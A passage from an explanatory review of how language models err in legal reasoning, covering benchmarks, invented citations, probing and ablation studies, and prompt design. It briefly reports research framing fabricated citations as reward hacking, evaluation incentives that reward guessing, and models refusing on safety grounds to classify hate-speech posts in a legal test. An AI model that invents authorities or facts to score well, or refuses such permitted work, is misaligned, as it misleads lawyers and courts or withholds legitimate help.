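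| Model | F1 for rioting | Macro-F1, seven sections | Average expert rating | Explanations rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (open) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 3.83 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.51 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 3.16 | 10 |

Llama received some of its zeros for cases where it gave no explanation. InLegalBERT, a small classifier trained on Indian legal text and then on these cases, reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 but gave no reasons. The published averages differ by a few points from the mean of the scores for the individual sections, so GPT-4's small lead over DeepSeek means little.

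GPT-4 can predict the right offence and still get the subsumption wrong, as it did in a case about a late-night dispute at a hospital. The appellant said that he and the chief medical officer had exchanged heated words, and that a scuffle broke out when outsiders arrived. The medical officer reported that the appellant had come at the head of "a bunch of hooligans", assaulted him and threatened other staff. GPT-4 correctly predicted section 147 but relied on the scuffle, whereas the experts had marked the medical officer's report.

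Under sections 141 and 146 of the Penal Code, rioting requires an assembly of at least five people with an unlawful common object, and force or violence by at least one of them in pursuit of it. A scuffle shows force, but not an assembly, its size or a common object. GPT-4 took the fight from the document and invented nothing, but it asserted several elements based on a fact that proves only one. Adhikary and colleagues conclude that the model reacted to surface signs of violence.

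The experts' passage is better because it includes a group and a purpose, but it omits how many people came. In another of the published examples, the experts marked an attack with axes and part of a plough as rioting, although only three attackers appear in the text. Either the extract leaves out other participants or the label is wrong. The marked passages are therefore good evidence of which facts lawyers found important, but they are not complete subsumptions.

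The ratings are similarly limited, because the experts judged whether an explanation supported the section the model had predicted, without checking each element of the offence. For murder, they gave full marks to a sentence about an axe blow to the neck and the victim's death, although the reader has to infer the intent to kill. It is also hard to understand why a sentence about compensation for land received a 4 as support for section 201, causing evidence of an offence to disappear, while a sentence about handing over part of a severed head received a 0. The average of 3.91 out of 4 therefore shows that the experts usually saw a connection between the explanation and the section, but not that GPT-4 had established the offence.

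### PLawBench and the step that came first

A rubric that lists the necessary steps for each case can catch an omission directly. BenGER's rubric did not do this, although Nagl and colleagues did flag long solutions with shallow subsumption. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, wrote about 12,500 such criteria for 850 questions on Chinese law, which 39 legal experts adapted from real cases. There are three kinds of task:

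- In 60 consultations, a client tells an incomplete or misleading story and the model has to ask the right questions.
- In 750 case analyses, the model gives a conclusion, the relevant facts, its reasoning and the statutes.
- In 40 drafting tasks, it turns a client's disordered account into a statement of claim or a defence.

The consultations test how a model deals with missing facts. A client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the elements of criminal fraud are absent or still unclear. Under the rubric, a model earns points for asking about missing facts that affect the legal outcome, and it can lose all its points for presenting speculation as fact. If a client asked about A's case, the model should ask about the unknown motive.

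In the case analyses, each key fact is worth 5 points and each reasoning step 10. Where the steps depend on each other, the model gets points only if it takes them in the right order. The table shows the share of available points for six of the 24 models.

| Model | Weights | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes | Whole analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 83.6% | 65.5% | 53.6% | 68.0% |
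| GPT-5.2 | closed | 88.3% | 60.4% | 48.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | closed | 77.8% | 65.0% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | open | 91.9% | 60.1% | 42.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 82.9% | 61.6% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 4B, no thinking | open | 90.0% | 44.8% | 23.8% | 53.7% |

The small Qwen model picked out the facts better than any of the three closed models in the table, but it earned less than half of the points for reasoning. Finding the relevant facts is evidently much easier than connecting them to the law. The best open model came within three points of the best closed one, a far smaller gap than in the German and Swiss tests. The strongest open models in the test come from Chinese companies and may have been trained on more Chinese law, which could explain the smaller gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. On case analyses, its scores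 had a correlation of 0.81 with those of human experts.

Shi and colleagues also examined 200 low-scoring case analyses and recorded which errors occurred in six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0, Claude 4.5, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Error | Models in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| Key facts omitted | all six |
| Core statutes missing | all six |
| Steps in the wrong order | all six |
| Reasoning steps missing | all except Claude 4.5 |
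| Logical jumps | all except Claude 4.5 |
| General and special rules confused | all except Gemini 3.0 |
| Outdated or repealed version of a statute | all except DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Right citation with wrong content | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0, Qwen3-Max |

The table records only whether an error occurred, so one missing step counts as much as fifty. It does not show that Claude 4.5 never skips a step. The list for case analyses also has no entry for invented facts, so it provides no evidence about how common they are.

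A special rule takes precedence over a general one in the situations it covers. Most German scholars consider section 211 a special rule in relation to section 212. A model would confuse the two in A's case if it found an intentional killing, applied section 212 and stopped there. Its subsumption under section 212 would be complete and correct, so checking only the elements of that section would not reveal that section 211 displaces it.

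A dispute over cryptocurrency mining machines is the clearest example of a missing step. The buyer paid 50,000 yuan, including 2,000 for shipping. The machines delivered were not the agreed model, the buyer refused them, and the seller neither replaced them nor refunded the money. Both parties knew what the machines were for, and the seller knew that the state did not allow such sales. The question was whether a court should order the seller to return the 50,000 yuan with interest.

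The first step in the reference solution is to check whether the contract is valid. Because it is void, the second step applies the rules on returning what the parties exchanged, and the third addresses interest based on both parties' fault. The model started with breach of contract and allowed the buyer to withdraw on that ground. It did not separate the shipping costs from the price, and it awarded interest without accounting for the buyer's share of the fault. Each later step might have been sound if the contract had been valid.

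Shi and colleagues describe this as a skipped step, but they also report that the model treated the contract as valid because it found no explicit legal prohibition. The model therefore touched on validity but misstated the law. Careful reviewers might disagree about whether to classify the case as a missing element or a misstated rule.

In another example, a couple had divorced on paper but continued to live together, and the question was how to divide lottery winnings. A judge model gave the same answer 76.5 of 80 points without a rubric and 49 with a rubric that listed the steps. The answer discussed fraud in connection with a receipt but not the possibility of a serious misunderstanding, and it left out an article on dividing joint property. This one example was chosen to illustrate the method, so the average effect may be smaller.

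### Invented authorities are a separate problem

Public discussion of legal hallucination is mostly about citations to judgments that do not exist. Such a citation can appear in a solution whose subsumption is flawless, and a solution that cites only real judgments can still invent facts, such as a wait in the hall.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early measurement. It tested four models on questions about randomly selected American federal cases, such as whether a case existed, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. The models had to answer from memory, and they gave false information between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. All four models are now long out of date.

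Dahl and colleagues distinguish answers that conflict with the prompt, with the training data or with the facts of the world, and they measured only the last kind. An invented fact about A conflicts with the prompt, so their percentages do not apply to it. Dahl and colleagues also suggest that a model's departures from the prompt can sometimes be useful to lawyers, for instance by removing unnecessary information from an argument. Leaving out an irrelevant fact is useful in a subsumption, but inventing a fact changes the case that the solution is supposed to decide.

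Courts still receive filings that cite invented authorities. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases in Damien Charlotin's database on 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The database covers court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track every fake citation in court filings. It therefore cannot provide an error rate, and the fall in new cases is not evidence that subsumption has improved.

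### What a reviewer has to compare

Checking whether a citation exists is easy to automate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million. Finding out whether a judgment supports the point it is cited for still requires a careful reading. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer corrected a brief with invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks, but left in the false descriptions of the cited cases.

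A state court rule mentioned in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A solution can meet this standard and still contain all five errors. For example, it could cite a real judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, quote the definition of perfidy correctly and then invent the fact that A waited in the hall. Checking the judgment would not reveal the invention, because the judgment contains nothing about A.

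A reviewer has to compare the solution with the law and with the facts of the case:

1. List the elements before reading the solution, and look for each one in it. A skipped element leaves no false sentence to notice. For A, the list must include the intent required by section 15.
2. Compare each definition with the statute and the courts' wording. This exposes the invented presumption about sleeping victims.
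3. Trace each fact in the solution back to the case. This exposes the wait in the hall.
4. Check whether the facts satisfy the whole definition. The scuffle at the hospital fails here, and so does the bare assertion that A exploited B's defencelessness.
5. Compare the result with the findings on the individual elements.
6. Go through the case again and look for important facts that the solution never used.

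Software can catch some of these errors. Mishra and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed many invented facts when it had to judge a step of reasoning in a single pass. They therefore used one call to the model to write questions about the step and another to answer them from the supplied text. If an answer contradicted the step, the system marked the step as invented. A question such as "Where was A before entering the room?" could expose the invented wait in the hall. The scuffle would pass because it is in the document, and a lawyer would still have to decide whether it amounts to rioting.

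## What inside the model could cause these errors

A reviewer can find a missing element by comparing a solution with the case, but can't tell from the comparison why the model left it out. The right remedy depends on the cause. Statute text in the prompt can supply a rule that the model never learnt, but it may do little if the model has learnt the rule and fails to apply it.

### Five candidate causes

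Research on legal errors and on hallucination in general suggests five causes. They can act together, but each predicts a different pattern of mistakes.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overlapping wording | Errors fall between offences described in similar words, and rise when the decisive fact appears in unusual words. |
| Unequal frequency in training data | Errors run mostly in one direction, towards the commoner term or offence. |
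| Everyday or foreign meanings | Errors lean towards the ordinary sense of a term or towards another country's law. |
| Missing knowledge | The model also fails when asked directly about the rule. |
| Knowledge that is present but unused | The model answers direct questions about the rule correctly and still picks the wrong offence. |

### How a preference survives a decisive fact

The probabilities for the next token start out as scores s, which a formula called softmax converts:

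P(i) = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ.

Suppose only two words can come next, "Mord" with a score of 2.0 and "Totschlag" with a score of 1.2. "Mord" then has a probability of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.2) ≈ 7.39 / 10.71 ≈ 0.69, and "Totschlag" has a probability of about 0.31.

Now suppose that B was awake and forewarned, so that *Totschlag* is correct, and that these scores reflect only how often each word follows the description of a stabbing. If the forewarning raises the score of "Totschlag" by 0.5, its probability rises to 0.43, but "Mord" is still more likely at 0.57. The forewarning would have to add more than 0.8 to make "Totschlag" the more likely word. At a temperature near zero, the software always writes "Mord", so the output looks as if the forewarning had no effect.

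The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so this is the Bayes calculation for similar offences in another form. With 80 thefts for every snatching, as in the Chinese collection, the gap between their scores would start at ln 80 ≈ 4.4. Training on text pushes a real network's scores to reflect both frequency and evidence, though the network does not store them as two separate amounts.

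A model learns from how often a term appears in text, which can differ from how often courts apply it. Newspapers and crime novels probably mention murder far more often than *Totschlag*. A model could therefore lean towards murder even in a country where courts convict more people of the lesser offence.

### Everyday and foreign meanings

The everyday meaning of *heimtückisch* (perfidious) could mislead a model. In ordinary German, the word suggests deceit or cunning, but the courts' definition of perfidy requires neither. Stabbing a sleeping man doesn't take deceit or cunning, so a model that relied on the everyday meaning would deny perfidy and apply section 212 to A. The scholars who require a cunning method reach the same result, but the model would not have given their argument for it.

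Foreign law could mislead the model in a similar way. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern, without testing it, that much high-quality training text is in English and that legal knowledge from one jurisdiction often doesn't carry over to another. The lower scores on Swiss law than on international law in the Zurich exams fit this concern, but the Swiss questions may have been harder. A direct test would change only the country named in a question about a killing and count how often the answer used the wrong country's rule.

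### What the older charge classifiers had learnt

The evidence on wording goes back to the 2022 study by An and colleagues, in which the BERT classifier changed snatching to robbery far more often when the weapon was a knife than when it was a baton. They found the same pattern with theft, which becomes robbery if the thief uses violence against pursuers or guards. BERT kept the charge of theft in 26% of cases when the thief hurt pursuers with a switchblade, but in 88% when the thief used pepper spray on the guards.

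The team also examined the classifiers' internal numbers. Two law graduates labelled the sentences of 685 cases by the element each one concerned. The team then froze each trained classifier and fitted a probe, a simple second classifier, to predict these labels from the first one's internal numbers. For Lawformer, the network trained on legal texts, the probe reached an F1 of 60% to 84%, depending on the offence, against 19% to 27% for random labels. Lawformer's internal numbers therefore contained information about the elements.

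But the probe did slightly better on Lawformer before the model was trained to predict charges. An and colleagues conclude that the ordinary meaning of a sentence is often enough to identify which element it concerns, and that the later training added shortcuts. Lawformer had learnt to connect failure to repay money with misappropriation of funds, and did so even in a case where the failure came after the investigation had begun and so had no bearing on the charge.

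A further test produced an error similar to the skipped elements in written solutions. Every sentence about one element was deleted, so the classifier should have found the defendant innocent. Lawformer still predicted the original charge in 88% of cases without the sentences on the mental state, and in 71% without those on the conduct. The training data contained only about 230 innocent defendants, so Lawformer had few examples from which to learn when to acquit. These classifiers also write no reasons, so the result may not carry over to a model that works through the elements in text.

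### Trade-secret factors in three open models

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) applied probes to current open-weight models, using a catalogue of 26 factors. These are standard trade-secret facts like those in the test on distinctions between cases. One factor is that a competitor could work out the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering).

The team generated 6,992 short passages that each expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. A person checked 220 of the passages and agreed with the labels on 217. For each factor, the team trained a probe to detect it from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B as they processed the passages.

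AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a passage with the factor than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. On passages held back from training, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

A classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words also came close to 1. The passages with and without a factor differed so clearly in vocabulary that separating them required no legal understanding. The result therefore shows that the models contain information about the factors, but not that they can separate a legal concept from the words that usually express it. They need to make that separation to tell similar offences apart.

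Zhang and Ashley also tested how compactly the models encode this information. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best single feature for each factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and the best five gave 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random features.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best predictor of two closely related factors, whether someone could reverse-engineer the secret and whether the defendant did. A lawyer has to distinguish these, because the possibility of reverse-engineering the secret doesn't show that the defendant did so. In the two larger models, different features best predicted the two factors.

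Qwen3-1.7B may still be able to tell the two factors apart even though they share a feature. Passages about the mere possibility of reverse engineering make up roughly 3.5% of the negative examples for actual reverse engineering. If the probe had ranked these passages at chance, its AUC could not have exceeded about 0.98, but with all the internal numbers it reached at least 0.998. The internal numbers therefore contained the distinction, though here too the probe may have relied on wording.

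### Facts that a model knows but does not use

In the Indian study, models could quote sections they then failed to apply, which suggests that a model can have knowledge without using it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this outside law with 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. This has the same structure as a choice between two similar offences that differ in one element.

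The first prompt contained only the two scientists' names and the description. In separate questions, the team asked the models whether they knew the relevant fact about each scientist. In a third condition, the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles.

| Model | Errors, names only | Errors when both facts were known | Share of all errors with both facts known | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
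| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 0% |

Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is weak evidence of how it compares with the other models. Every model made a large share of its errors even though it had answered both separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain these errors.

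In the last column, supplying the profiles removed nearly all errors, including those where the model already knew both facts. So if adding statute text improves a legal answer, that doesn't prove the model had lacked the rule. Statute text may also help less than a profile, because a profile states the decisive fact. Section 211 names perfidy, but the lawyer must still decide whether a sleeping man is unsuspecting.

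Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to common associations, which in their theory can outweigh the path that leads to the right answer. For example, a prompt might ask for a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and give Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as options. Relativity is so strongly linked to Einstein that a model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not".

Their data contradict the simplest version of this idea, that models generally prefer famous names. They measured fame by the length, page views and links of Wikipedia pages, and found that the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. A general preference for famous names would have made the share higher among the errors. They suggest that the link between a person and a particular attribute matters instead, which would also fit BERT's link between knives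 and robbery.

The mathematical support is weaker than it may appear, because the main theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the model's preference between the two candidates. That assumption almost guarantees that the more frequent association wins. Hu and colleagues add that a model may avoid the error if it has often seen the two candidates together in training. Textbooks constantly discuss *Mord* and *Totschlag* side by side, so the theory gives no clear prediction for this pair.

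A second set of 500 everyday questions puts the decisive condition in the prompt, as a legal case does. The motivating example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there. Error rates across the set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. In the same way, the fact that B was asleep could fail to affect a model's answer even though the case plainly states it.

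### Switching off neurons

None of these experiments changes anything inside the network. Onami and colleagues did so in seven open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters. They looked for neurons, single units that each output one number, on which legal answers depend. For a neuron with output h, an input x and the correct answer y, they calculated

A = h · ∂P(y | x) / ∂h.

This score estimates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron's output were zero. The team averaged the score over training questions, selected the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons and set their outputs to zero on new questions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. They used multiple-choice questions from Chinese, American and Swiss law, and four tests from other fields such as medicine and mathematics.

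| Model and legal test | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese | 68.4% | 0.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, Swiss | 24.0% | 4.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Chinese | 28.5% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Swiss | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |

Onami and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are essential to the task and random ones are not. The first row fits this conclusion well. In other rows, switching off random neurons tripled the score or cut it by four fifths, so the control is too noisy to isolate a legal effect on those tests.

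Random guessing among five options would average 20%, so a model that scores 0.1% has probably stopped producing usable answers, which is a more basic failure than losing its knowledge of the law.

Some of the selected neurons mattered for all seven tests (2,055 of 5,570 in Llama-3.1-8B). After Onami and colleagues excluded these, switching off the rest mainly harmed the test on which they had been found. The three legal tests shared relatively many neurons, and in three models, switching off the neurons for one legal test had a weak tendency to harm the others too. The researchers see this as a sign that some components serve law across jurisdictions. However, the shared multiple-choice format could explain part of this pattern, and in several models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense.

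Even a cleaner result would only be about legal questions in general. The experiment did not test for neurons that represent a particular element of an offence or make a model prefer one of two similar offences.

### Hallucination as guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at OpenAI, offers a more general explanation for invented facts and authorities. It argues that ordinary training produces false statements even when the training text contains no errors, and that the usual tests then reward guessing.

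The argument about training compares writing with sorting. Anyone with a language model can use it to sort true statements from false ones by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write falsehoods. In simplified form,

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the rate of false output, and err_sort is the rate of mistakes when sorting an equal mix of true and false statements. |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from actual frequencies, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

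This fits invented authorities, since a minor judgment may appear only once in the training data. It fits the confusion of murder with *Totschlag* less well, because many texts repeat the definition of perfidy. Another part of the theory fits that confusion better. It uses the example of an old type of model that predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model could use only "out of", so it could not use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Current models can read the whole case, so they would make a comparable error only by giving B's sleep too little weight.

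Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, and the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 · 3 = −1.8 on average.

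A legal rubric can create the same incentive. If it awarded points for discussing base motives and deducted none for invented facts, a solution that invented jealousy as A's motive would score higher than one that left the motive open.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how much the scoring rule matters. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered the plain accuracy score from 0.49 to 0.42. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that prevents false answers. The experiment doesn't show that such scoring caused the models to hallucinate.

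*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to that question by comparing open models before and after the later stages of training, which include training on preferred answers. The questions covered American federal case law, science and medicine. Asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with fabricated or misused citations from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. In the original models, the share fell from 9% to 1%, though they rarely cited anything. The contrast was almost as large in law as in the other fields.

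Naboulsi also predicted from the incentive account that the later training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure sources, but that pattern did not appear. The further-trained models may simply be following the instruction to provide citations. Determining which explanation is right would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Critics of the incentive account

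*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the emphasis on incentives. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues text in a plausible way. In their view, it has no access to the world and cannot detect when it lacks grounds for a statement, so better scoring changes its style but not the cause of its errors. As evidence, they cite their own experiments, in which an external checker compared claims with a formal knowledge base and blocked every false answer.

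Part of this argument is weak. A transformer must always produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes this point when it denies that hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) refers to evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Also, an external checker's success in blocking errors does not show what caused them.

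*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two positions. In its account, basic limits and flawed data cause a baseline of errors, which scoring rules then amplify. A checker is hard to use on a legal solution because no knowledge base records whether B was unsuspecting.

### What experiments have changed

Of the possible causes, wording has the best support from intervention experiments. An's team changed single facts, and Li and colleagues made a classifier confuse snatching with other offences less often by changing which words it attends to. Both studies used older classifiers, and nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a current open-weight model.

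Hu's team tested the unused-knowledge explanation by changing what the prompt contained. Their results show that the errors depend on the model having to recall and apply the facts together, but they don't show what happens in the network. The evidence for the role of frequency in training data is correlational. To test it experimentally, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on different proportions of two offences and compare their errors. Of the five causes, everyday and foreign meanings have the least evidence.

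Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or amplifying a single feature to see whether the output changes. In the case of A and B, a researcher could look for a feature that responds to an unsuspecting victim, weaken it while the model solves the case, and check whether the answer changes from *Mord* to *Totschlag* while the rest of the solution stays intact. No published study seems to have traced the confusion of murder with simple intentional homicide to a mechanism inside a model.

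## Supplying the law and the order of examination with the question

Users can put statutes, definitions, worked examples and an examination scheme in the prompt without changing the model. This works with closed models as well as open ones, and when the law changes, someone only has to edit the text. Fine-tuning is therefore worth the effort only if it beats a well-prepared prompt, not just a bare question.

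### A prompt for the case of A and B

The prompt below is invented, but it combines kinds of help that researchers have tested.

> Law in force on the date of the act: [full text of sections 15, 211 and 212 of the German Criminal Code]
>
> Definition: An offender kills perfidiously by acting with hostile intent and consciously exploiting the victim's unsuspecting state, and the resulting defencelessness, in order to kill. People who lie down to sleep without fear of attack count as unsuspecting.
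>
> Answer these questions in order and quote the facts that support each answer. If the facts do not settle a question, write "not stated".
>
> 1. Did A cause B's death? If not, stop.
> 2. Did A act with intent? If not, stop.
> 3. Was B unsuspecting when the attack began? If not, go to 6.
> 4. Was B defenceless for that reason? If not, go to 6.
> 5. Did A consciously exploit this, with hostile intent?
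> 6. Do the facts show any other murder criterion?
> 7. Does anything justify or excuse the act? If so, stop.
> 8. Section 211 applies if the answer to 5 or 6 is yes. Otherwise section 212 applies.
>
> Facts: [the case of A and B]

The definition rules out the everyday meaning of perfidy, and the numbered questions make a skipped element easy to spot. But the prompt's writer had already picked three sections from the Code and knew that B's sleep would be the difficult point. The model may also ignore any of these lines, and its answer to question 8 may not match its answer to question 5.

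### Short guidelines and full judgments

Wardas and Matthes tested which form of the law helps language models most, using 891 clauses from German employment contracts, 112 of them void. Two lawyers grouped the void clauses by why they were void and wrote a short rule, called an "examination guideline", for each group. One covers bans on assigning wage claims. The 24 guidelines average 27 words, while the court rulings behind them average more than 3,700.

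The models classified each clause with no law in the prompt, with all 24 guidelines, or with the full text of statutes and rulings. The full-text setup simulated a perfect search. A void clause came with exactly the sources that made it void, and any other clause with two sources, on the same topic where possible. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the three classes (valid, unfair and void) in proportion to their size.

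| Model | Law in the prompt | Weighted F1 | Share of void clauses found | Share of "void" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.70 | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | full texts | 0.72 | 37% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | guidelines | 0.80 | 80% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | none | 0.62 | 32% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | full texts | 0.75 | 49% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | guidelines | 0.76 | 65% | 56% |
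| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | none | 0.37 | 91% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | guidelines | 0.67 | 98% | 51% |

Weighted F1 doesn't show most of the effect, because 697 of the clauses are valid and a program that always answered "valid" would score about 0.69 without finding a single void clause. The share of void clauses found is more informative, since a missed one can expose an employer to a lawsuit. GPT-4o found about 30 of the 112 void clauses without help, 41 with the full texts and 90 with the guidelines. DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same weighted F1 with either form of law, but it found more void clauses with the guidelines and wrongly flagged fewer valid ones with the full texts.

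DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the test, accepted 27% of the valid clauses when given no law and 58% when given the guidelines. A list of recognised grounds for invalidity seems to reduce the over-critical reading that Wardas later found in other reasoning models.

The 80% figure probably overstates how well the models would do on a new contract. The lawyers wrote the guidelines from the same void clauses that the test used, so every void clause had a matching rule. The prompt also forbade the models to call a clause void unless it broke one of the rules, so they would miss a new kind of void clause. Wardas and Matthes conclude that models working from full texts remain well behind human lawyers. That is plausible, since lawyers drew the guidelines from those texts, but no lawyers classified the clauses under the same conditions. In the Indian study, too, statute text alone brought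 only a small gain once the system had to pick the sections itself.

### Section 130 and sections that do not exist

A model that scores better when given legal text has not necessarily applied that text. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) checked for this in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* They asked four open-weight models whether 150 invented social media posts were punishable as incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. The provision covers anyone who, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace, incites hatred or calls for violence against certain groups, or violates human dignity by insulting or defaming them.

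The prompts drew on three levels of law. The constitutional prompts concerned whether freedom of speech under Article 5 of the Basic Law protected the post. At the statutory level, the models received either the number of section 130 alone, its text, or a series of questions about its elements. The case-law prompts added the courts' definitions and decided examples. The table shows each model's agreement with legal experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance.

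| Prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, number only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Article 5, text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Section 130, number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Section 130, text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Questions by element | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Questions and definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Questions, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

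The experts reached 0.79. Laypeople reached 0.48 with a guide to the elements and 0.31 with the statute text alone. No model exceeded 0.41, and giving the models more law did not reliably help. Adding examples may have hurt performance partly because the models often refused, on safety grounds, to answer prompts that contained more hate speech.

Prompts that gave only a section number produced surprisingly good results, evidently because Command R+ was picking out hateful posts whatever section the prompt named. When Ludwig and colleagues replaced section 130 with section 120, which concerns freeing prisoners, the model's agreement with the experts' labels for section 130 rose to 0.52. With section 1000, which does not exist, it was still 0.41. When they supplied the text of a wrong section, its agreement fell to 0.07 or less, as it should, but Qwen 2's stayed well above chance.

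The models' answers were also contradictory. Given only the section and article numbers, Command R+ classified 60% of the posts as both protected speech and punishable, or as neither. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test with a wrong section number is easy to repeat on newer models and would also work for murder. If a model finds A guilty of murder under an unrelated provision, it has recognised a shocking killing but has not applied section 211.

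### Six steps and eight examples

Newer models benefited more from concrete law. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on detecting posts that are criminal under sections 185 to 187 (insult, defamation and intentional defamation). The team had 3,263 labelled German tweets, about 13% of them criminal, and tested four open-weight models with 4 to 26 billion parameters.

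The shortest prompt named only the sections of the law. Longer prompts added a description of the offences or a scheme of six yes-or-no steps, such as whether the post targets a person or a specific group and whether it expresses an opinion. In the most detailed version, the model answered each step in a separate call and a program derived the result. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.534 with only the section names to 0.592 with separate calls. The strongest model, Gemma-4 26B, did better with all six steps in one prompt than with separate calls.

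Adding eight labelled example posts raised the average score from 0.495 to 0.574. The team had expected more from retrieval, in which software searches a collection for the examples that best fit each new post, for instance by shared keywords or similar meaning. For Gemma-4 26B, the best of several retrieval methods averaged 0.709, compared with 0.696 for random selection. The team also drew 30 random sets of eight examples and used the best set for every post. With the six-step prompt, this fixed set scored 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the best retrieval method. Its lead may be slightly inflated because the team used 300 of the labelled posts to choose it.

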